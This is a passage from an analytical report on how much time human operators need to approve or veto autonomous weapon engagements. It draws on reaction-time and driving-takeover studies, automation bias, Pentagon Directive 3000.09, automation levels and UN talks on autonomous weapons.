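Attackers can cause such bursts deliberately. Ousborne describes French and Swedish manufacturers advertising missiles that could arrive almost simultaneously by adjusting their thrust or flying through set waypoints. His term "raid density" covers both the number of targets and their arrival rate. He worried mostly about equipment, because many ships had only a few fire-control channels, each able to guide interceptors against one target at a time. If a ship has two channels and each intercept occupies one for ten seconds, the ship can engage at most two missiles every ten seconds, however quickly its officers approve the intercepts. The formula for reviewers also works for channels if c is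 the number of channels and r is the time each intercept occupies one.

### What one slow step costs

Suppose a targeting process takes 18 minutes of machine work and two minutes of human approval. If the machine work becomes ten times as fast, it takes 1.8 minutes and the whole process takes 3.8, a little over five times as fast as before. If it becomes a hundred times as fast, the process takes 2.18 minutes. Even if the machine work took no time, the approval would still take two minutes, so speeding up the machine work alone can make the process at most ten times as fast.

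This is Amdahl's law, which originally concerned programs that only partly benefit from running on several processors at once. *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, an article in the Journal of Usability Studies, applies it to people working with computers. If the computer's share of a task takes time Tc and the person's share takes Tp, the greatest possible speed-up from a better computer is Tc/Tp + 1. If the computer takes 18 minutes and the person takes two, the limit is a tenfold speed-up. According to the article, letting the two work at the same time doesn't change the basic result, because there is less to overlap as the computer's share shrinks.

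How much a commander gains by removing a human approval step depends on the deadline, which is not part of Amdahl's law. As the machine steps get faster, a two-minute approval ends up taking nearly the whole cycle, so removing it seems to be the best way to save time. But the time saved matters little if the target will stay put for an hour. If the window is only one minute, a two-minute approval is too slow however fast the machines are.

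The time a person takes can also change. According to *The Tortoise and the (Soft)ware*, basic reaction times and short-term memory have hardly changed in a century of experiments, but better tools can still make the human part of a task easier. One of its examples is a chart, which lets people see the highest point instead of searching a list for the largest number. A clearer display that cut the approval from two minutes to one would raise the limit from ten to 19, but this wouldn't be worthwhile if the officer saved the minute by checking less.

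The slow step may be a weapon's flight rather than a human action. In the two-shot example with the slower interceptor, the machine time, M, was 19.6 seconds, of which the first interceptor's flight took 14.6. If the radar, software and launcher all became instantaneous, M would fall by only about a quarter. The flight time of an artillery shell or a drone limits the cycle in the same way.

### The algorithm and the rest of the cycle

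For the same reason, the speed of one algorithm is a poor guide to the length of a cycle. Suppose the ship's classification software identifies an object in 20 milliseconds. Before that, the radar has to scan three times to produce a reliable track, and afterward the result has to reach the launcher and the interceptor has to fly. The whole cycle takes 19.6 seconds, so software ten times as fast would shorten it by only 18 milliseconds, or less than a tenth of one percent.

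In their study of tank combat, Lu and colleagues write the length of an OODA loop as the sum of its four stages and give each stage a minimum duration. Each minimum includes an interval for exchanging information between parts of the force. If that interval is three seconds, the loop takes at least 12 seconds even if deciding takes no time. The equal intervals are assumed rather than measured, and a real network would probably have both fast and slow links. Still, the equation shows that communication can take up most of a cycle even when every computer is fast.

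Boyd's four steps leave out such delays. In *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial-Intelligence-Enabled Command and Control*, Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021) see this as one reason people who use the loop to model military command put too much weight on speed. The loop also leaves out planning and the conditions for stopping. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer tried to correct this with his dynamic OODA (DOODA) loop. He treated command as the control of something that responds late, and argued that a model of it has to include the delays throughout the process. A report may take time to reach the commander, an order to reach the unit, and an action to show its effect.

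A delay before results appear causes problems that faster decisions can't fix and may make worse. For example, software might check once a second whether an incoming missile is still there and order a launch if it is. If the first interceptor takes 14.6 seconds to arrive, the software will order 14 more before then unless it counts the interceptors already in flight. Checking ten times a second would only use up the ship's interceptors sooner. A person who repeats an order because the first has had no visible effect makes the same mistake more slowly.

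Brehmer's loop identifies where to look for delays, but an analyst still has to measure them. Simpson and colleagues use it as the basis for a proposed command system for a whole theatre of war, where delays may last days. They fear that AI could keep recommending decisions rapidly after events have stopped resembling anything it has learned. They support this concern with argument rather than trial results, but it is plausible because the longer an action takes to show its effect, the more decisions a fast system makes before any evidence can show that it is wrong.

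### What a test range can measure

Engineers on a test range can measure most of M directly. They can fly a target drone towards a ship, record when the radar first picks it up, and time each step from then until the intercept. They can also measure how long the launcher needs between shots and how close to the ship an interceptor can still work.

M will vary from one trial to the next, so a test report should give the slow cases alongside the average. Suppose the system usually takes 7 seconds but takes 12 in one trial out of 20. Against the slower missile detected at 5 kilometres, the slack is usually about 6 seconds but occasionally about 1. An officer who plans on having 6 seconds would be too late in some of the attacks where the machine is slow.

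W is harder to establish because much of it depends on the enemy. The attacker chooses the missile's speed and height, how much radar energy it reflects, whether it manoeuvres at the end, and how many others arrive with it. Detection range depends on both sides and on the weather. Testing the radar against a drone flying at a height of 5 metres doesn't establish that an enemy will fly that low.

Ousborne describes how the US Navy dealt with this by specifying the threat along with the required performance. A ship had to have a certain probability of escaping a significant hit, given the number of missiles, their arrival rate, and limits on their speed, height, signature and manoeuvres. Planners then divided the task among the parts that detect, control and engage. They set one group of requirements for 1998 and another for after 2004 because they expected the missiles to improve.

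A figure for slack therefore needs the same kind of condition attached, as in "twenty-three seconds of slack against one missile at 900 metres per second, detected at 27.6 kilometres". Without those conditions, others cannot check the figure, and it becomes wrong as soon as an opponent buys a faster missile. Ousborne observes that weapon designers study the defences they have to beat and adapt to them, as they did when they built missiles to fly below the radar's view. The enemy also sets the arrival rate λ when the targets are incoming missiles, but commanders set it themselves when they choose targets for their own strikes.

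## How much time a person needs to approve or stop an action

The next step is to compare the slack with the time a person needs. People can press a button about a fifth of a second after a signal appears, but they need 20 seconds or more to judge how fast half a dozen nearby cars are moving. A ten-second cycle leaves plenty of time to press a button but too little to judge the cars' speeds.

Most measurements of human response times come from psychology laboratories and driving simulators, where researchers can repeat the same event hundreds of times. Weapons crews have different training and face different dangers, so these times are only a guide to how fast they can respond.

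### Reacting and choosing

The shortest time is simple reaction time, in which a person makes one known response to one known signal. *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015) reports a test in which 1,469 adults in New Zealand pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted monitor and mouse delays. Other large studies report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, and Woods and colleagues attribute part of the difference to slower equipment.

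These people sat in a quiet room, had practised 20 times, and knew that the next bull's-eye would appear within a couple of seconds. They still failed to respond properly to about 3 percent of the signals in a four-minute test. An officer on watch may wait weeks for a signal and then has to recognise it. A person therefore needs at least a fifth of a second to stop an action, even by reflex.

Choosing between responses takes longer. The Hick-Hyman law relates the average reaction time T to the number of equally likely options N:

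T = T₀ + a log₂ N

T₀ is the time for seeing the signal and moving the hand, and a is the extra time for each doubling of the options. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* calls this formula the more recent form of the law. Hick's version used N + 1 because he counted "no signal" as another possibility. According to *Information Theory and Cognition*, Hick drew partly on experiments that the German philosopher Merkel ran in 1885. Merkel's subjects rested their fingers on ten keys and lifted the finger that matched a numeral, with Arabic numerals for the right hand and Roman numerals for the left.

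If T₀ is 250 milliseconds and a is 150, a person takes 400 milliseconds to choose between two options, 550 for four and 700 for eight. The figure for four options is realistic, since *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites large studies that found averages of 556 and 728 milliseconds with much the same four-choice test. Some financial-market researchers use a similar figure, 650 milliseconds, as a human limit.

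When some options are more likely than others, the law uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, instead of log₂ N. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes the law in this form. Two equally likely options have an entropy of one bit. If an officer expects to approve 99 requests out of 100, the entropy is only about 0.08 bits, and the predicted average falls from 400 milliseconds to about 262 because approvals come quickly. The rare refusal generally takes longer than the average, which is a problem if the officer is there to make those refusals.

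Practice can remove the delay that extra options cause. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports studies in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. Drilling operators may therefore save a few tenths of a second, provided they already know what each signal means.

### Recognising a situation and taking back control

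People can recognise a familiar kind of scene very quickly. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an experiment in which viewers grasped the gist of a picture shown for 20 milliseconds. It also cites one in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second detected 70 percent of the obvious cancers and 30 percent of the subtle ones, compared with 98 and 74 percent when they had unlimited time. The extra time helped most with the subtle cases, which are presumably where a commander most wants a human check.

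Much of the evidence on how people take over from a machine comes from driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all done in simulators. They measured takeover time from the alert or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Individual drivers vary more than these group averages do.

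The slow and fast groups often had different tasks. In one experiment, drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, they had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Across the studies, the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency. People evidently use some of the time they have, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have acted sooner.

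In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from four manufacturers' reports of 1,143 takeovers in real cars. That is less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, though the drivers and events may not be comparable.

Either average would be a poor deadline. Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are right-skewed, meaning that a minority of people take much longer than the rest. One study they cite found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a common right-skewed shape, one driver in 20 would need more than 7.8 seconds and one in 100 more than ten. EE World reports that drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

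### Rebuilding the picture

A driver can grab the wheel before he knows what is around him or, in Boyd's terms, act before he has oriented. In one simulator study that Lu and colleagues cite, drivers looked up half a second after the alert and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but took about three seconds to check a mirror.

Lu and colleagues tried to measure the orienting separately. They showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. Afterwards the viewers placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked which were faster or slower than their own. Their placement stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgment of relative speed was still improving at 20 seconds. The viewers were young, had nothing else to do, and were watching a handful of cars that never changed lane or speed, so a crowded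 radar display could well take longer.

Other driving studies give similar times. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. According to Lu and colleagues, the drivers needed at least eight seconds to spot a hidden pedestrian as reliably as drivers who had been in control throughout. *Take over!* gives about seven seconds for drivers who had been looking at something else.

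Skilled control takes even longer to return. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off a driving simulator's automation either every six minutes or whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. They steered more steadily when they could predict the handover, which suggests that people intervene better when they expect to.

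Even a timely intervention may not work at once. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined recordings from ordinary roads, including 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the car came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average margin was smallest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. A veto can also take time to work, so if a weapon needs a second to cancel a launch, the officer has one second less to decide.

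### Checking a target and asking someone else

Approving a strike usually takes more than understanding the scene. The officer may have to confirm the target with a second sensor, check it against a list of protected sites and speak to a superior or a lawyer. Takeover studies don't include these steps, so an analyst has to estimate the total time by adding up how long each one takes.

Suppose an officer spends 20 seconds on the display, 15 seconds on each of two checks and a minute on a call to his superior. He needs 110 seconds, more than half of it for the call. Better software might shorten the checks, but it won't make the superior answer sooner. If the superior is already talking to someone else, the officer also has to wait for that conversation to end.

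### What makes people slower

People who watch for a long time while little happens become less likely to notice a signal. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half-hour. Wang and Pinto also note evidence that a low workload can worsen performance. This is a particular problem for a veto, because the supervisor has less to do as the machine gets better.

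People also respond more slowly when they do something else while waiting. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds to the average takeover time, and having closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, although few studies tested closed eyes. Drivers who had already been through one takeover in the experiment were a second faster the next time, so some of the delay comes from surprise.

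Stress from a short deadline tends to make people respond faster but less well. Liang and colleagues find that drivers with very little time respond sooner but overreact. In one simulator study, drivers who had five seconds before hitting an obstacle braked and steered more abruptly than drivers who had seven. A crew that meets a tight deadline in trials may therefore be making more mistakes, and a report that gives only response times would not show them.

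Simultaneous alarms also slow people down. Wang and Pinto describe the "psychological refractory period", a short interval after one signal during which people cannot respond properly to the next. One theory they discuss is that people can choose only one response at a time, so an officer would have to answer simultaneous alarms one after another, as with the eight missiles in the earlier example.

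Engineers can reduce the delays caused by poor displays and controls. In a handful of studies that Zhang and colleagues compared, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to an alert they could hear or feel than to one they could only see. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates head-up displays with takeover times about 15 percent shorter. Under Fitts's law, pointing takes longer when a target is farther away or narrower, so a small "abort" button in the far corner of a screen is poor design.

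### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can also lead people to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how suggestions presented as coming from an AI system affected radiologists' judgment. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82 percent to about 46 percent.

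The experiment was small, and only a few of the radiologists were in the most experienced group. The researchers also gave wrong suggestions far more often than a good system would. The experiment may therefore understate the bias, because people who seldom see an error have less reason to look for one. The radiologists showed this bias without the time pressure of an incoming missile, so giving a person more time probably doesn't remove it by itself.

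Automation bias also makes approval times hard to interpret. If officers who used to take a minute to decide on each target now take five seconds, they may have become more skilled or stopped checking. A commander could find out which by mixing some wrong targets into a drill and counting how many the officers refuse.

### How aviation and nuclear power allow for human time

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the crew about nearby aircraft. If a collision looks likely, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend, which the pilots normally carry out by hand. TCAS is designed on the assumption that they begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of the first advisory, and within two and a half seconds of any later change to it. The US aviation regulator, quoted in a Flight Safety Foundation article, says the system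 depends on "immediate and correct crew response".

Five seconds can be enough because pilots have trained to follow the advisory without first working out whether the other aircraft is a danger. The wording of the instruction matters too. Version 7.1 of TCAS replaced the callout "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust" with "Level-Off, Level-Off", which the FAA's booklet says makes the required action clearer. The military equivalent would be a crew that ceases fire whenever a certain alarm sounds. TCAS is a much weaker precedent for an officer who has to decide whether the machine is right, because its designers wanted pilots to defer to it.

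Nuclear engineers first ask whether a person should do a task at all. The American Nuclear Society's standard *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how a plant calculates, validates and documents the time requirements for manual actions. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, describes an earlier approach in which the standard helps to determine whether operators may perform a safety action or an automatic system must. The times a design allows should fall within the range of "empirically valid response times", so engineers can't just assume that operators will be fast.

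*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007) covers the actions plant operators take by hand during a fire. The basic test compares the time available with the time required. An action is feasible if the crew can complete it in time, and reliable if they can do so consistently.

The same test works for weapons. If S is the slack, P is the time a person needs and B is a buffer for slow people and bad days, a designer should rely on the person only if

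S ≥ P + B

If there are 12 seconds of slack and a veto takes eight, the buffer is four seconds. If P is an average, the buffer has to cover everyone slower than average. Liang and colleagues propose a similar rule for cars, giving the driver the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They add that too long a buffer can also do harm, because a driver who sees no danger may mistake an early warning for a false alarm.

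As with the ship, the result depends on when the clock starts. In 2008, a reviewer of a draft about manual actions at nuclear plants asked whether "less than 30 minutes" meant from the event or from its detection, according to comments published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

### Time to veto and time to approve

A reasonable working range for a veto is 2 to 10 seconds. Two seconds applies to a trained person who is already watching, gets an alert he can hear or feel, and has one familiar action to take on a prearranged cue. This is close to the average for urgent takeovers, so a designer would need to add time for slower people. Ten seconds applies to someone who has to look up from other work and take in the layout of a simple scene before deciding whether to stop the machine. Both figures assume one engagement at a time and a stop command that works immediately. In under two seconds,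 a person may still manage to press the button, but he is reacting to the alarm and has hardly judged the target.

The working range for an *approval* is 30 seconds to 10 minutes. The lower figure is for an officer who knows the situation, needs no one else's consent, and has a single target and a clear display that already shows all the evidence. He spends about 20 seconds working out where things are and how they are moving, and the rest on one check and the decision. The upper figure allows time for several checks and a conversation with someone who is available. It is an estimate based on those steps, not on an experiment, and a disputed identification could take hours.

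The ship in the earlier example had 82 seconds of slack against the slower missile, detected at the horizon, which is enough for a quick approval. Against the faster missile it had 23 seconds, enough for a veto but not for a quick approval. When the captain also wanted time for a second shot, three seconds remained, enough only for an officer who was already watching for a particular cue. In each case the weapon would have to hold fire while the person decided.

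## Who selects and who engages: the functional side

An officer with 23 seconds of slack can veto a launch only if the weapon allows it. It might wait for his order, fire unless he stops it, or fire whatever he does, and the speed of the incoming missile doesn't determine which. Defence officials and diplomats classify weapons by whether a person or a machine selects the target and engages it. They have written down very little about how long a person should have to decide.

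### The Pentagon's categories

The most widely cited definitions come from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The department issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or group of targets for engagement.

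An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It still counts as an autonomous weapon despite the override. The definition seems to require less than a veto. A gun that its supervisor can stop only after it has fired at the wrong aircraft might still qualify, if the department regards the damage up to then as acceptable.

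A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that an operator has selected, but the machine may do nearly everything else, including finding and tracking objects, pointing out possible targets, ranking the ones the operator has chosen, deciding when to fire and steering the munition as it nears the target. Homing missiles that find their target after launch also qualify, provided crews use them in a way that makes them likely to detect only the targets the operator chose.

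In semi-autonomous use, the operator has to choose a specific target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a selected target, but a model of tank does not. An officer who sends a drone against the six tanks on a certain road is using it semi-autonomously. If he sends it to attack any tank of a certain model that it can find, the drone selects the targets and he is using an autonomous weapon. A drone that offers both modes has to go through the reviews for autonomous weapons.

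The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities or mines, even though a sea mine selects and engages a ship without anyone's approval and so fits the definition of an autonomous weapon.

These definitions may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days, or until about 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command (AP, 2026, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*). That requirement concerns who has authority, not how fast they must use it. Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the update was still pending in late July, and complained that people routinely confuse the existing categories.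 No new text seems to have become public since then.

### A slow autonomous weapon and a fast gun

A loitering munition is an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, lists Harpy-class loitering munitions, which hunt for radars, among the older weapons that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

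Suppose a crew launches such a munition towards an area where they expect enemy radars. It circles for two hours before it picks up a signal, and has enough fuel for ten more minutes. In that time, an officer could check where the radar is and what stands next to it, and then approve the attack. If the munition dives without approval, it is an autonomous weapon, even though the engagement was slow enough to include the officer. Its designers may have had another reason to leave the officer out, such as jamming. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, because a drone that needs approval is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link.

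An anti-aircraft gunner might pick out an aircraft on a screen and hold down the trigger while a computer predicts where the aircraft will be, corrects the aim fifty times a second, and releases each burst when the barrel lines up. No gunner could do this by hand, but the gun is still semi-autonomous because the gunner selected the aircraft and the directive lists the timing of fire among the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may perform. If the crew switches to a mode in which the computer also picks the aircraft, the gun becomes an autonomous weapon, even though the computer runs no faster.

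| Weapon | Who selects the target | Pace of the machine's part | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile aimed at a bridge | Mission planner | An hour's flight | Semi-autonomous |
| Loitering munition hunting radars | The munition | Two hours' search, ten minutes to spare | Autonomous |
| Gun aimed by computer | Gunner | A correction every 20 milliseconds | Semi-autonomous |
| The same gun in automatic mode | The gun | A correction every 20 milliseconds | Autonomous |

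The times are illustrative. All four combinations exist, so nobody can infer from a weapon's speed whether a person selected its target.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive's central rule requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each engagement or to be able to veto it. Before development begins, senior officials check whether the design allows for judgment in planning and using the weapon. That judgment can therefore come hours before the attack, for instance when a commander chooses where to send a loitering munition.

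Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense. Nor does it require human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems, although Annett and Giordano (2026) write in *Losing the Loop* that it does. Under such a rule, the category of autonomous weapons would hardly make sense.

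A Pentagon official quoted in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may well describe current practice, but the policy doesn't require it, and practice may change. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. In this report's terms, human approval would give way to something closer to a veto. The doctrine gives speed as a reason for possibly going further, to "completely autonomous systems".

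The confusion also matters in contracts. AP reported that the AI company Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. The directive has no category with that name, so two parties could sign the same sentence while one means weapons that nobody can override and the other means every weapon that selects its own targets.

"Meaningful human control" is a different standard, which campaigners have promoted since about 2013. It has no agreed definition either, but it roughly requires that people understand what a weapon is likely to do in a particular attack and can affect whether it does it. An officer can exercise judgment without having control after launch, for example by thinking for a whole day before launching a munition that he can't recall. If he has an abort button but only half a second to press it, he has a means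 of control but no time to judge whether to use it.

The campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, object to meaningful human control because they think it assumes machines with little autonomy and a supervisor who manages every detail. They would rather borrow from mission command, in which a leader states the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk and lets subordinates work out the rest. This is in effect prior authorization, and it would suit a munition that loses its radio link.

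Mission command, however, relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders. A lieutenant who sees that his orders no longer fit the situation can do something else that serves the commander's aim. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles behind mission command. Until machines can clearly meet those principles, a commander would have to give a machine much narrower limits than he gives a lieutenant.

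Congress may write parts of the directive into law. A defence bill under debate in 2026 would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but it does not specify what human judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The loose wording lets one rule cover both a homing torpedo and a missile shield, but it gives reviewers no way to settle a disagreement about whether three seconds for a veto is appropriate.

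### Too little time, too many targets

Speed comes up at one point in the directive, in an exemption for some defensive weapons. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the forces put it into use. To be exempt from this review, a weapon must have an operator supervising it, as many close-range naval guns do, and may select and engage only *materiel*, meaning equipment and not people. It must also defend a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

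Time-critical attacks leave people too little time to respond, and saturation attacks involve more targets than people can handle, but the department defines neither term and doesn't specify how many seconds is too few or how many targets is too many.

Unless "time-critical" is defined with a figure, the exemption could be narrow or wide. If it means that the crew has no time for even a quick approval, which takes about 30 seconds, the ship with 23 seconds of slack would qualify and the ship with 82 seconds would not. But an official could just as easily call every missile attack time-critical. Whether an attack counts as saturation depends partly on how many officers the ship has on watch. Eight missiles, each needing a ten-second review within 23 seconds, would saturate a ship with one officer on watch but not a ship with four, so a navy could meet the condition by cutting its crews.

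The exemption also relies on supervision in the cases where supervision is hardest. With three seconds of slack, an officer can respond to a cue he has been waiting for, but can do little else. In a longer attack, he can still switch the gun off after one mistake and before the next. That would satisfy the department's definition of supervision, but it wouldn't prevent the first mistake, such as shooting at an airliner that the gun had mistaken for a missile.

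An exempt weapon skips only the senior review. It must still undergo testing and legal review and follow the rule on human judgment. A neighbouring exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets, and its wording doesn't limit it to time-critical or saturation attacks. A gun on a drone ship could therefore skip the senior review even if its operators had an hour to decide.

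The directive's one other rule about time requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a "timeframe" and area that match what the commander and operator intend, and otherwise to stop or request further input. The commander decides how long that timeframe is. A two-hour limit on a loitering munition, for example, usefully restricts how long it may search for targets, but it doesn't give anyone a minimum time to think.

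### Automation levels and the timed veto

Engineers had a finer scale long before the directive. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation in their work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. At the lowest level a person does the whole job, and at the highest the computer does it and decides whether to tell anyone. At level 5 the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6 it carries out the action unless a person stops it. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the person.

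Level 6 gives the person a veto. In the 1978 list, the computer tells the person in plenty of time to stop it. A widely used version that Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000 gives the person a restricted time instead. Neither version specifies how long the person has, although the veto works only if that is long enough to use it.

Suppose a weapon shows a countdown before it fires. Ten seconds would give most officers time to veto the shot, but two seconds would be enough only for an officer who was waiting for the signal. If the countdown lasted a fifth of a second, the weapon would fire before even that officer could press the button. It would still formally operate at level 6, but the officer would have no more control over the shot than at level 7.

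An enemy can cause this change by buying a faster missile. The defending ship then has time only for a shorter countdown, and the officer may lose his veto even though nobody has altered the ship's software or its official category.

The 2000 paper also split a task into gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, which is close to Boyd's four steps. Each part can have its own level of automation. A targeting system might sort sensor data with hardly any human involvement and still wait for approval before it fires. Annett and Giordano worry about such arrangements because a machine that ranks and filters the information has already made part of the decision before the person sees the results. A single label such as "level 5" describes only the approval, not the sorting.

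The Pentagon's category of operator-supervised weapons includes both level 6 and level 7. Depending on the weapon, the supervisor may get a warning before each shot or may only be able to stop firing that has already begun.

### China, the Red Cross and the UN talks

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines and blinding lasers, but they still have no agreed definition. The weapons are usually described by function. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), for instance, describes them as weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions, whether or not they use AI.

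China's position paper of 2018 set a much higher bar. It gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human intervention or control during the whole task.
- Nobody can terminate them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions and targets.
- They learn and extend their own capabilities in ways that people did not expect.

Few armed forces would want a weapon that met all of China's criteria. Hepworth and colleagues call these criteria technologically and logically implausible, and note that China based its support for a ban on them.

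The "impossibility of termination" criterion comes closest to addressing speed, but it concerns whether a way to stop the weapon exists, not whether anyone has time to use it. A gun with a working off-switch does not meet this criterion, even if it finishes firing before its operator can press the switch. A 2022 Chinese paper described acceptable weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time, but that description sets no time limit for the suspension to take effect.

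The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. The restrictions in its 2021 position would limit how long a weapon may operate, over what area and on what scale, and would require that people be able to intervene in time and switch it off. This requirement comes closer than anything in the other positions to setting a human reaction time, but the Red Cross gives no figure either.

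Its concern with predictability applies to slow weapons too. Anews points out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where. The longer a munition searches, the more can change below it. When a ship's gun fires within a second of activation, the situation is probably still the one its captain saw. If a munition circles for two hours before striking a radar, a convoy of refugees may have reached the radar by then.

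Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". The new phrase combines the Pentagon's term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". Like the directive's "appropriate", it doesn't specify how much of either is required, and it sets no time for exercising them. Before the treaty's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, the group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but did not decide whether it would legally bind states.

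The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. It gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Nearly 100 states pressed for binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Decisions under the convention need consensus, so one state can block them. The Red Cross said it regretted the result. Published accounts of the agreement mention no minimum time for a human decision, though the group could still add one by 2028.

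### Five seconds

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt.

Five seconds falls within the working range of 2 to 10 seconds for a veto. It would probably be enough for a trained supervisor who is already watching, but not for someone who first has to work out what is happening. The group itself warns that tight deadlines and trust in the machine lead supervisors to approve its decisions without scrutiny, and five seconds would prevent only the most extreme cases of this.

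Congress would also have to specify whether the five seconds apply to each target or to each person. If eight targets appear together and their countdowns run at once, one officer has about 0.6 seconds for each. If the rule gave him five seconds for each target in turn, reviewing all eight would take 40 seconds.

The exemption for time-critical defences makes sense, because a ship with three seconds to spare can't wait five. It also means that the rule would mostly apply to weapons that already leave time for a human decision. For a loitering munition with ten minutes to spare, the law could require a wait much longer than five seconds.

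### When a confidence score is the trigger

The functional categories are hardest to apply when a person sets a rule in advance and a machine's estimate triggers the action. White describes "predict-act" systems that work this way, acting once their confidence passes a preset threshold. For example, a commander might set a defensive system to fire at any approaching aircraft that it rates at least 95 percent likely to be hostile.

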